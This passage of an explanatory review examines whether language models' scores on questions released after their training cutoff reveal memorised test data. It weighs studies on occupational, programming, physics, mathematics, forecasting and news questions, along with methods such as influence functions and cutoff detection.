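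A model can evidently do equally well on the exams of 2020 and 2026 and still depend heavily on their format. That fall of 30 points is unrelated to the exams' dates. It also doesn't show that the model had memorised the exams, since listing every true statement is harder than choosing among five combinations.

### Questions about jobs

*ORQA* reports the most striking evidence for this view. Fourteen of the fifteen models tested did at least as well on questions from sources published after their training cutoff as on questions from older sources. The 480 multiple-choice questions cover 116 occupations, from dentists to sheet metal workers, and come from the websites of regulators, licensing boards and professional societies. One asks what concentration of anaesthetic gas is acceptable when a vet operates on a large animal. Each model answered every question three times without web access.

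| Model | Pre-cutoff accuracy | Post-cutoff accuracy | Cutoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 76.5% | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.1% | 76.5% | +20.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 72.6% | +21.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3% | 77.8% | +18.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, scoring about two points lower on the later questions. *ORQA* takes the overall pattern as a sign that professional knowledge transfers to new sources and that contamination did not inflate the scores.

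These gaps are suspiciously large, since they should be close to zero if ability simply carried over. There is no obvious reason for a model to do better on questions about documents written after its training data ended, so the later questions were probably easier. That difference in difficulty could hide a real benefit from exposure to the older material.

The way the questions were chosen may have made the older ones harder. *ORQA* discarded any question that three smaller models could all answer from memory, which probably removed many well-known facts from older sources. Easy questions from newer sources may have passed this filter more often because the smaller models had not seen those sources.

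The dates are uncertain too. The comparison left out more than half of the questions because they had no usable date, leaving 219. Of these, 86 had a year in the web address, and the other 133 were given a rough date based on their source website. Even when a document's date is correct, the information in it may be older. For example, a safety page from 2025 may repeat an exposure limit that has been in force for decades.

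Some of the assumed cutoffs also look too early. *ORQA* uses a January 2025 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic says the training data for the earlier Sonnet 4.5 runs to July 2025. Some of the supposedly new sources may therefore have been in the training data.

Finally, there are very few new questions for the latest models. GPT-5.4 had three, so its 77.8% is seven correct answers out of nine attempts. *ORQA* calls the comparison directional and plans a larger set of questions from after every model's cutoff. The comparison is reasonable evidence against a large drop on questions of this kind, but it can't show that the true gap is zero.

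### Contest problems by year

In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a drop on programming problems, where the early evidence for memorisation was strongest. They collected 322 interactive problems from contests such as Codeforces and the International Olympiad in Informatics. In an interactive problem, the program gets some of its data only by requesting it while running. For example, it might have to find a certain zero in a hidden row of zeros and ones by making a limited number of requests for the sums of different stretches of the row.

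To check for contamination, Li and colleagues plotted six models' success rates against the year each problem was released. They argue that if a model depended on memorised solutions from a particular period, its curve should drop sharply. All six curves changed gradually.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each point on the curve is an average over all the problems released in that year or later:

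$$M(Y) = \frac{\sum_{y \ge Y} n_y\, a_y}{\sum_{y \ge Y} n_y}$$

Here *n_y* is the number of problems released in year *y* and *a_y* is the model's success rate on them. Averaging over the years hides a sudden drop in the success rate. Suppose the same number of problems is released each year from 2019 to 2025, and a model solves 60% of those released up to the end of 2023 but only 40% of the later ones.

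| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in that year | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Point on the curve | 54.3% | 53.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The model has a cutoff gap of −20 points, but the curve never falls by more than seven points from one year to the next. It declines gradually, much as it would if the problems had been getting slightly harder. Plotting the yearly success rates with each model's cutoff marked would be a much better test. The published curves make a collapse like GPT-4's unlikely, but they could easily hide a gap of ten points.

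### Physics problems without published answers

Another approach is to use questions whose answers nobody has published. A good score on these is direct evidence that a model can answer new questions, even without an older set to compare them with.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 research calculations contributed by physicists who had worked them out but not published them, in fields such as fluid flow, particle physics and cosmology. A leading expert on the topic could typically solve one in about a day or less. Each answer is a number or series of numbers that would be very hard to guess. Five AI agents tried every problem once with web access and once without.

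| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's 49 solutions cost about $2.30 per problem. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions. No model solved the one problem it failed, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

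Many of the problems are variations on published work. One is about a black string, a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. The physicists who contributed it had published a similar calculation in five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem has four dimensions. An agent has to adapt the equations and then write a program to solve them numerically. Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer, so recalling or finding the paper was not enough.

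But exposure to published papers clearly helped. Many of the problems depend on specialised formulas, and the best models could solve nearly all of them without looking anything up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A model can both remember and reason, and GPT-6 Astra apparently did so on these problems, much as a physicist would.

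The results are strong evidence of high accuracy on new problems of a familiar kind. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends a known result with known techniques. They do not claim that the test shows originality. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a related problem when the first one is too hard.

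The problems may not have been entirely new to the models. A few of the experts had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some of the material reached a developer. They have since published all 50 problems, so the test will be less useful for models trained after October 2026.

The way answers are marked also matters. Chandra and colleagues checked only the final numbers. *PHYRD* (2026), another test based on physics research, also checks whether a model has met all the requirements of a problem. It reports that models often complete individual derivations without meeting all the requirements, and sometimes apply a calculation where the theory behind it doesn't hold.

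Mathematicians run a similar test called First Proof, in which experts read complete proofs. The problems arise from the contributors' own research, and their solutions are unpublished. In June, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven out of ten right in the second batch. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system now gets one attempt per problem, and about 30 referees mark the proofs without knowing which system wrote them. They give separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. The attribution mark is useful here because a correct proof may rely on an idea from an older paper without crediting it.

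Each batch of First Proof has only ten problems, so luck on one or two of them can change a score a lot. It is still a harder test of new material than most, because a proof has to be right at every step.

### Forecasts

Forecasting is the surest way to test a model on answers it hasn't seen. Other unpublished answers may leak, but the answer to a forecasting question, such as what next month's interest rate decision will be, doesn't exist until the event happens.

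Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. For a yes-or-no question, the score is essentially

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

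where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots' score is about −15. An average of −0.26 means that the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcomes differed by only about a quarter of one per cent, if we use a geometric average.

The bots' average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The spring 2026 difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), but it doesn't prove that the two teams were equally good, because results vary greatly from question to question. The best professionals still did better than the best single bots, taking the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best.

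Other comparisons also support this view. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test. But the human forecasts date from 2024 and the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

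*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters. The news agency AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

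These results support the claim that models can do well on new questions, but they don't measure the difference in performance before and after the cutoff. Once an event is in a model's training data, a question about it tests memory, so there is no fair set of old forecasts to compare with the new ones. Bots can also usually search the news, so a good forecast doesn't show that the underlying model knows about recent events.

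Some questions about later events are also of a familiar kind. A model trained on decades of text about elections and interest rate decisions can estimate fairly well how often the favourite wins or a central bank surprises the markets. It can apply those estimates to an event next month, much as a doctor applies knowledge from old textbooks to a new patient.

### New kinds of problem

The evidence is more mixed when the kind of problem is new, and it is hard to say what counts as new. In a modest example, Li and colleagues took 150 of their interactive problems and made a second version of each that gives the program the hidden data at the start. This is the usual format for programming problems, and models have probably been trained on far more examples of it. GPT-5.2 solved 76.7% of the problems in the usual format and 51.1% in the interactive one.

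Interactive problems are also harder, because the program has to choose which queries to send, so unfamiliarity can't explain all of this difference. But some models do seem to have misunderstood the format. In 40% of the failures of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, its program stalled. Li and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes treated an interactive problem as an ordinary one, so its program never sent any queries.

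At the other extreme, AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found one before. This is the best evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what they have seen.

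A famous success shows what agents can do, but not how often a model would succeed on a new problem picked at random, because people hear much less about the problems on which agents fail. Mathematics also has an advantage that many other fields lack, since a computer can check a formal proof, which lets agents try a huge number of ideas and discard the bad ones.

Theoretical physics has been a less successful case. When Chandra and colleagues published their results in October 2026, agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough there, although the best ones could solve nearly every calculation in the test. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. A high score on new problems of a familiar kind therefore doesn't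 guarantee success at open-ended research.

Researchers could also use dates to test invention, but the results would need careful reading. Suppose they ask a model to invent a way of training AI that works as well as one published after the model's cutoff, and it achieves a tenth of the published method's gain. A newer model, whose training data describes that method, achieves half. The improvement could come from having seen the method, but the newer model would probably also be better at planning experiments, writing code and interpreting results, which could explain the improvement too. The comparison therefore wouldn't show that models do well at research only when they have seen the answer.

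One way to separate the effect of knowing the published method from that of general ability would be to give the older model a description of the method. If it then did as well as the newer model, knowledge of the method would explain the difference. If it still did worse, general ability would have to explain at least part of the difference. Testing the newer model on a different, still unpublished method would also help, because it would not already know that method.

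## The view that the drop depends on how the questions are written

Some researchers argue that the cutoff gap depends heavily on how the test questions are written. To make a dated question from a physics paper, for example, a researcher can blank out words in the abstract or write a new problem from one of the theorems. The publication date is the same either way. If they are right, some of the drops and flat scores in earlier studies came from the way people wrote the questions.

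Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Test of Time*. They began with a puzzling result from another group's paper, *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025), which had tested three models on questions that a language model wrote from theorems in mathematics papers. All three did better on questions from 2025 papers, which came out after their cutoffs, than on questions from 2022 papers. A drop would have been less surprising, since chatbots are probably trained on many research papers.

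### Questions generated from theorems

To test whether the result held more widely, Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned suitable theorems into questions, each with a single answer that takes more than five steps to reach, and GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate questions. About one paper in twenty yielded a usable question. After a human check, 1,643 questions remained.

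Eight models then answered them without web access. The table gives each model's cutoff gap in percentage points.

| Model | Training cutoff | Gap in physics | Gap in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 |
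| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 |

The 16 gaps average +2.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78), so the models did slightly better on questions from papers they could not have seen.

That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 gaps as independent even though all eight models answered the same questions. If the questions from the later papers happened to be easier, most of the models would have improved together. The improvement is also mostly in physics, where the average gap is +3.6 points, compared with +0.8 in mathematics. The two drops in mathematics are no more conclusive. For o3-mini, only about 200 of the mathematics questions predate the cutoff, so chance alone could produce a gap of around eight points.

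Zhang and colleagues call the improvement a puzzle. They suggest that the rapid growth of arXiv may have brought in more trivial papers, which would make the later questions easier. As in *ORQA*, this difference in difficulty could hide a modest benefit from exposure. The experiment is good evidence against a drop of 20 points on questions like these, but a true drop of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

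The researchers also read 500 randomly chosen wrong answers. In 51% the model misused a theory or formula, in 42% it misunderstood the question, and in 7% it miscalculated. A typical misuse was to apply Fubini's theorem, which lets one change the order of integration, without checking that the theorem's conditions held. Most of these errors are failures of reasoning rather than missing facts, which may help explain why the date made little difference. But the researchers don't compare the errors before and after the cutoff.

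Some of the misunderstandings may result from unclear wording in the questions. One physics question printed in the paper asks for the limit of an expression containing a function called *K*^SSP but doesn't define the function. A reader would need to know the source paper or recognise its notation to understand what to calculate.

### One paper, two kinds of question

To test whether the wording was responsible for the missing drop, Zhang and colleagues also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers, using o4-mini to remove five meaningful words or phrases from each abstract. A model that has memorised the abstract can recall the missing words, whereas it has to work something out to answer a question generated from a theorem.

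One of their examples uses the abstract of Neri and Powell's *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024), a paper about sequences of random quantities that settle down over time. The first blank is in a phrase about the stability of "[blank] processes", where the missing word is "stochastic". Other missing words are "martingales" (a mathematical model of a fair game) and "quantifier". A specialist could guess some of these without having seen the abstract, but having seen it would help.

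The generated question concerns an ordinary sequence of numbers that only rises, or only falls, and stays between −*K* and *K*. Such a sequence must eventually have a quiet stretch, during which it moves by less than some small amount ε. If a stretch starting at position *n* has to last *g(n)* steps, how far along might one have to look to find a quiet one? The answer is

$$N = \tilde{g}^{(\lceil 2K/\varepsilon \rceil)}(0), \qquad \tilde{g}(n) = n + g(n)$$

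The brackets around 2*K*/ε mean "round up", and the superscript is the number of times the function is applied, starting from zero. To see why this works, we first check the stretch that begins at position 0. If the sequence moves by ε or more, that stretch fails, and we check the next one, which begins where it ended. Each failure uses up at least ε of the total range 2*K*, so at most 2*K*/ε stretches can fail. With *K* = 1, ε = 0.5 and stretches of ten steps, at most four can fail, so a quiet one begins no later than position 40.

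A good student could find this answer without having seen the paper. The theorem is also much older than the paper. Neri and Powell include it as background and refer readers to a 2007 essay by the mathematician Terence Tao and a 2008 book on logic. The question counts as post-cutoff for o3-mini, which has a cutoff of October 2023, because the paper came out in June 2024. But o3-mini may have learned the result from material published more than 15 years earlier.

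An abstract is almost always new text, while a theorem in the same paper may be an old result. The generated questions may therefore show no drop partly because some of their answers were public before the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their theorems were older results, so it is hard to say how much this contributes.

### Scores on the blanked-out abstracts

Scores on the fill-in-the-blank questions fell after the cutoff. The researchers tested three older models on abstracts from the papers used in *RealMath*, and three newer models on abstracts from 400 of their own papers. The table gives the share of blanks that another copy of o4-mini marked correct.

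| Model | Papers | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | *RealMath* | 33.9% | 30.0% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | *RealMath* | 48.1% | 42.9% | −5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *RealMath* | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | *Test of Time* | 49.7% | 49.0% | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | *Test of Time* | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | *Test of Time* | 34.2% | 32.7% | −1.5 |

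The reversal is clearest in the older models, which did better after the cutoff on generated questions but worse on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same set of papers. Two measures of word overlap with the right answer also fell for all three models.

However, the two tests differed in more than the type of question. In *RealMath*, the models answering generated questions also received the text of the paper up to the theorem, which would reduce any advantage from having seen the paper in training. The older papers in that collection are from 2022 and the newer ones are from December 2024 to March 2025. Changes in what mathematicians study, or in how they write abstracts, could account for some of a four-point drop between those periods.

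The evidence from the newer models is much weaker. The 400 abstracts have five blanks each, or 2,000 in total. Even if half came from before each model's cutoff, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points. All three gaps are smaller than that, and Llama 4 Scout scored slightly higher on abstracts from after its cutoff on one measure of word overlap.

### Rewritten programming problems and news questions

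Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove a known drop by rewriting the questions. They had o4-mini rewrite 400 programming problems from the first release of LiveCodeBench, published between May 2023 and March 2024, so that the same method would still solve each one. A problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about two weights in a list. In another, the round brackets in a string became square ones. The rewriting also changed the test cases to match, for example by replacing "abc" with "XYZ" throughout.

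GPT-4o and GPT-4 showed no clear drop on the rewritten problems. This result appears as a graph, without figures for the size of either model's gap before or after the rewriting. It may also depend almost entirely on GPT-4o. If the GPT-4 tested was the original version, with its September 2021 cutoff, all 400 problems came out after that cutoff, so it has no score on pre-cutoff problems for comparison.

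The researchers ran a similar test on news. They took dated events from Wikipedia's current events archive, turned them into multiple-choice questions and had o4-mini reword each question without changing the options or the answer.

| Model | Gap with original wording | Gap after rewording | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |
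| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |

All three gaps moved upwards. The researchers call the original drops significant, but give neither the number of questions nor a statistical test, so a gap of one or two points could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini had by far the largest drop, and about two thirds of it remained after the rewording. Missing knowledge would explain this well, because rewording a question doesn't supply the fact needed to answer it.

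GPT-4's drop of about one point with the original wording was much smaller than its 57-point drop in the *DecodingTrust* news quiz, which came largely from refusals.

### Why a gap can disappear

Rewriting can remove a gap in two ways, and they have opposite implications. The change in the gap is simply

$$\text{change in gap} = \text{change in new score} - \text{change in old score}$$

Suppose a model solves 60% of the old problems and 50% of the new ones. In the invented figures below, two ways of rewriting the problems both remove the drop.

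| Version of the problems | Old problems | New problems | Cutoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Rewriting A | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rewriting B | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Rewriting A makes the old problems harder for this model but leaves the new ones as hard as before. We should expect this if the model had memorised solutions and could no longer connect them with the reworded problems. The original drop would then have correctly indicated memorisation. Rewriting B makes only the new problems easier, perhaps because their original wording was unclear, in which case memorisation did not cause the original drop.

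Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation like the first. They suggest that rewriting changes the material so much that a model can no longer recall it, even if the source was in its training data. If so, a drop on the original wording does come from exposure, which supports those who treat such drops as evidence of memorised tests. The explanation mainly undermines the inference that a model with no drop has not seen the material.

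Choosing between the explanations requires knowing whether rewriting lowered the old scores or raised the new ones, but for the news questions the researchers report only the gaps. Another check would be to give both versions to people, or to a model trained before any of the problems appeared. If they found the rewritten problems as hard as the originals, a change in difficulty would be an unlikely explanation.

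Rewording a question also doesn't reliably stop a model from benefiting from earlier exposure to it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model with only 13 billion parameters reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions, and it therefore classifies reworded copies as direct contamination. The reworded versions were in the training data in that experiment and in the test in *Test of Time*, but in both cases the model had to connect two wordings of the same question.

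### Tracing questions to training documents

For more direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, a method of estimating how much a particular training document affects a particular answer. The idea is to ask how the probability of the answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so researchers approximate the effect:

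$$I(z) \approx -\nabla f^{\top}\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here *z* is a training document, and ∇*L(z)* describes the changes to the model's parameters that would make the document less predictable. Training pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why there is a minus sign. ∇*f* describes the changes that would make the answer more probable. A document gets a high score if training on it pushes the parameters in a direction that favours the answer. The middle term corrects for some parameter changes affecting the model much more than others. In that term, *I* is the identity matrix, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable.

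This requires access to the training data, so the researchers used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model whose training data is public. They chose 40 research papers known to be in that data and made one question of each kind from each paper. For each question, they ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by estimated influence.

| | Fill-in-the-blank | Generated question |
|---|---|---|
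| Source paper ranked first | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| Source paper in the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 40 papers. It supports the idea that generated questions have a weaker connection to their source in the training data. Some connection remains, though, because the source paper came first among 10,000 documents seven times in 40. If it had no special influence, it would come first about once in 10,000 attempts.

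The researchers' calculation ranks the documents, so Zhang and colleagues' description of the model as identifying the source document is misleading. A fill-in-the-blank question also repeats most of the abstract. When a document and a question share so much text, training on one and answering the other tend to involve similar changes to the parameters, so the overlap partly explains a high rank. A high rank doesn't show that the model used its memory of the paper to fill in the blank.

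Influence rankings also don't measure accuracy. The researchers don't report whether OLMo 2 answered the questions correctly, or whether it did better when the source paper ranked higher. All 40 papers were in its training data, so the experiment couldn't compare performance on material from before and after the cutoff. The experiment offers a plausible mechanism for the earlier results but doesn't show that this mechanism caused them.

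### Code that became easier to complete

Two years before *Test of Time*, Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024) found in *Concerned with Data Contamination?* that newer material isn't always harder for a model. They tested eight models on short Python functions written between 2018 and 2023, with 384 from each year. They removed the last statement of each function and asked the models to supply it. They also took a sample from after October 2023, later than any of the models' cutoffs. The table shows how often four of the models got the statement right on the first attempt.

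| Model | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | After October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 29.4% | 27.3% | 34.1% | 33.9% |
| WizardCoder | 40.4% | 34.1% | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31.8% | 28.1% | 34.1% | 37.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 53.4% | 44.8% | 50.5% | 56.0% |

All eight models did better on the latest sample than on code from any year between 2018 and 2022. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since they all completed the same functions. Still, the results are very different from GPT-4's sharp drop on recent Codeforces problems. Filling in one missing line is much easier than solving a contest problem, and the rest of the function helps a lot.

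Cao and colleagues suggest that programmers had begun to write code with AI assistants. They cite GitHub's 2022 report that its Copilot assistant was writing nearly 40% of code in popular languages such as Python. A model could probably predict new code more easily if a similar model had written it, because the style would be familiar.

As further evidence, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model can predict a text well. StarCoder's average perplexity was lowest on the code from 2023, although its training data ended in March 2022. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because they didn't check which functions an AI had written. Also, the code up to March 2022 came from a large public collection, while the later code came only from new GitHub projects with more than 50 stars, a sign of popularity. Popular projects may follow more predictable conventions.

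Cao and colleagues also changed the form of the 2021 code without changing what it did. When they replaced one type of loop with another, all eight models scored 1.7 to 11.4 points higher. When they added instructions to measure a function's running time and memory use, all eight scored lower, and WizardCoder fell from 40.4% to 24.5%. Some of the improvement with loops may come from selection, since only functions with loops could be changed this way. Even so, these differences are as large as many cutoff gaps, although the original code all dated from the same year.

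### No drop without a clean test

*Test of Time* interprets the flat scores on generated questions differently from its first version, *Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Memorization* took the lack of a drop as a sign that its questions resisted contamination, because questions that need several steps of reasoning can't be answered from shallow memory. It recommended generating questions in this way as a solution. By July 2026 the paper had dropped that claim and instead warned that contamination can be present even when scores don't drop.

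The later position is more cautious and easier to defend, because flat scores have three possible explanations. Generated questions might prevent a model from using what it has memorised. The memorised material might help equally in both periods, as when a new paper uses an old theorem. Or the new questions might be easier, which would cancel out the benefit of exposure to the old ones.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove a version of this point for forecasting tests in which a model predicts outcomes that are already known. They measure error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Suppose a model's average error on events before its cutoff is 0.15. Without any leaked information about the outcomes, its error could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1, the maximum.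 From the scores alone, the benefit of leaked information could be anything from 0 to 0.85, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range.

The error on later events doesn't solve the problem, because a model has more legitimate knowledge about some periods than others. Zhang and Stadie showed this by testing five leading models only on events settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of these events, although they could not have memorised any of the outcomes. If the cutoff had fallen between the two halves, the same difference would have looked like contamination.

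In forecasting, a partial memory can help almost as much as a complete one. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway from the estimate the model would have made without it to the true outcome, the squared error falls to a quarter of what it was, so the model gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. If something similar holds for other kinds of question, rewriting the questions would have to block nearly all of a model's memory to remove the advantage.

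Zhang and Stadie propose adding a reference from outside the test. Evaluators could look for a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should change more gradually, or compare the model with one that has an earlier cutoff, for which all the questions are new. Angulo and colleagues propose a check on the wording. Before scoring a model, evaluators would choose a set of changes that should not affect the ability being tested, such as new names and numbers. They would then report scores on both the original and the altered questions, with margins of error.

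## Whether a question released after the cutoff is really new to the model

All four views use a question's release date to judge whether a model could have seen it in training. That works only if three conditions hold, none of which is safe to assume: the training data really ends at the cutoff, the answer was not already public in some other form, and the model can't look it up during the test.

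### Blurred cutoff dates

*LLMLagBench*, from the University of Lodz, estimates a model's cutoff from its answers to questions about the news. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers chose 1,713 by hand, roughly seven for each week. They kept questions whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death, and rejected ones about scheduled events, such as the start of the Jewish New Year. The tested models had to answer from memory or write "I don't know". Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the official one.

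An algorithm then puts the scores in date order and looks for sudden changes in their average. In its simplest form, it picks the dates of change that minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m}\;\sum_{i \in \text{period } k} (y_i - \bar{y}_k)^2 \;+\; \beta m$$

Here *y_i* is the score on question *i*, *ȳ_k* is the average score in period *k*, and *m* is the number of changes. The first part measures how far the scores are from their period's average. The penalty β prevents small fluctuations from being counted as changes. If a model averages 1.7 until the end of 2024 and 0.1 afterwards, a single change improves the fit by far more than the penalty.

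| Model | Developer's cutoff | Date the model gives | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

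Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. The researchers call such dates partial cutoffs and suggest that Anthropic may have finished the main pretraining in early 2023, then added a limited amount of newer text.

This explanation is doubtful, because eleven models from nine companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, have their first drop within the same few days of February 2023. The companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training that week. The later questions may be harder, though they can't be much harder for every model, since Grok-4 has no drop until November 2024. Or a web source that all the companies used may have shrunk. The two Gemma models have the same official cutoff but different detected dates, so the estimate seems to depend partly on a model's size.

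For a before-and-after test, a drop before the official cutoff is a less serious problem than a drop after it. GPT-OSS-120B seems to know little about early 2024, but questions from those months still count as pre-cutoff. That would make the cutoff gap look too small, but the post-cutoff questions would still be new. GPT-3.5 Turbo is more worrying because its second drop comes seven months after its official cutoff, so it had apparently learned something about events in between. However, the version tested was newer than those in the first ChatGPT studies, so this doesn't show that those studies' post-cutoff questions were contaminated.

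Post-training is one way a model can learn material from after its cutoff. Anthropic says that the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include users' feedback and bug reports, as well as data users have agreed to share, but gives no separate dates for these. This data could easily be newer than the web pages, and a user may have pasted in a test question. But post-training adds later knowledge only if its data contains some. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) used 100 news events from after the cutoff of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Training the model on reasoning examples that contained no newer facts barely improved its knowledge of these events.

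Researchers can also use the wrong cutoff date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven months later than the date assumed in *ORQA*.

A single date may not describe all of a model's training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how well models could predict monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. The RedPajama models had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in their training data but were best at predicting versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the web pages in the rest of the data. New crawls pick up many old copies of articles, and software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. A model's knowledge of a subject can therefore be years older than its cutoff.

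### New questions about old facts

Pages dated after the cutoff can also cause trouble, because they may only repeat old material. Fact-checkers, for example, often write new articles about old facts. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, which covers multimodal fact-checking, where a claim may come with pictures or video. They collected 901 claims published in the last three months of 2025 and had six models write a fact-checking article about each one from memory.

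GPT-4o-mini then extracted the pieces of evidence from each model's article and from the professional fact-checker's. An algorithm paired pieces from the two articles to maximize their total similarity, and the researchers divided this total by the number of pieces in the professional article. If that article contains four pieces and the pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 0.6. The researchers called a claim potentially contaminated if it passed a threshold on all three similarity measures.

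The table gives the share of claims they flagged for four of the models, and each model's accuracy when it could search the web.

| Model | Cutoff | Claims flagged | Accuracy on flagged claims | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1% | 61.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | 23.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9% | 71.4% | 60.9% |
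| Qwen3.5-122B | Unknown | 29.3% | 74.6% | 63.7% |

He and colleagues give two explanations, based on four claims that they flagged for every model. Some new claims are directly about old facts. In December 2025, for instance, people were sharing a true story about an English town that cancelled its New Year fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, but this had happened in Scarborough in 2022. Other claims are new, but a model can check them by combining old facts. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. Trump was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so he would be too young.

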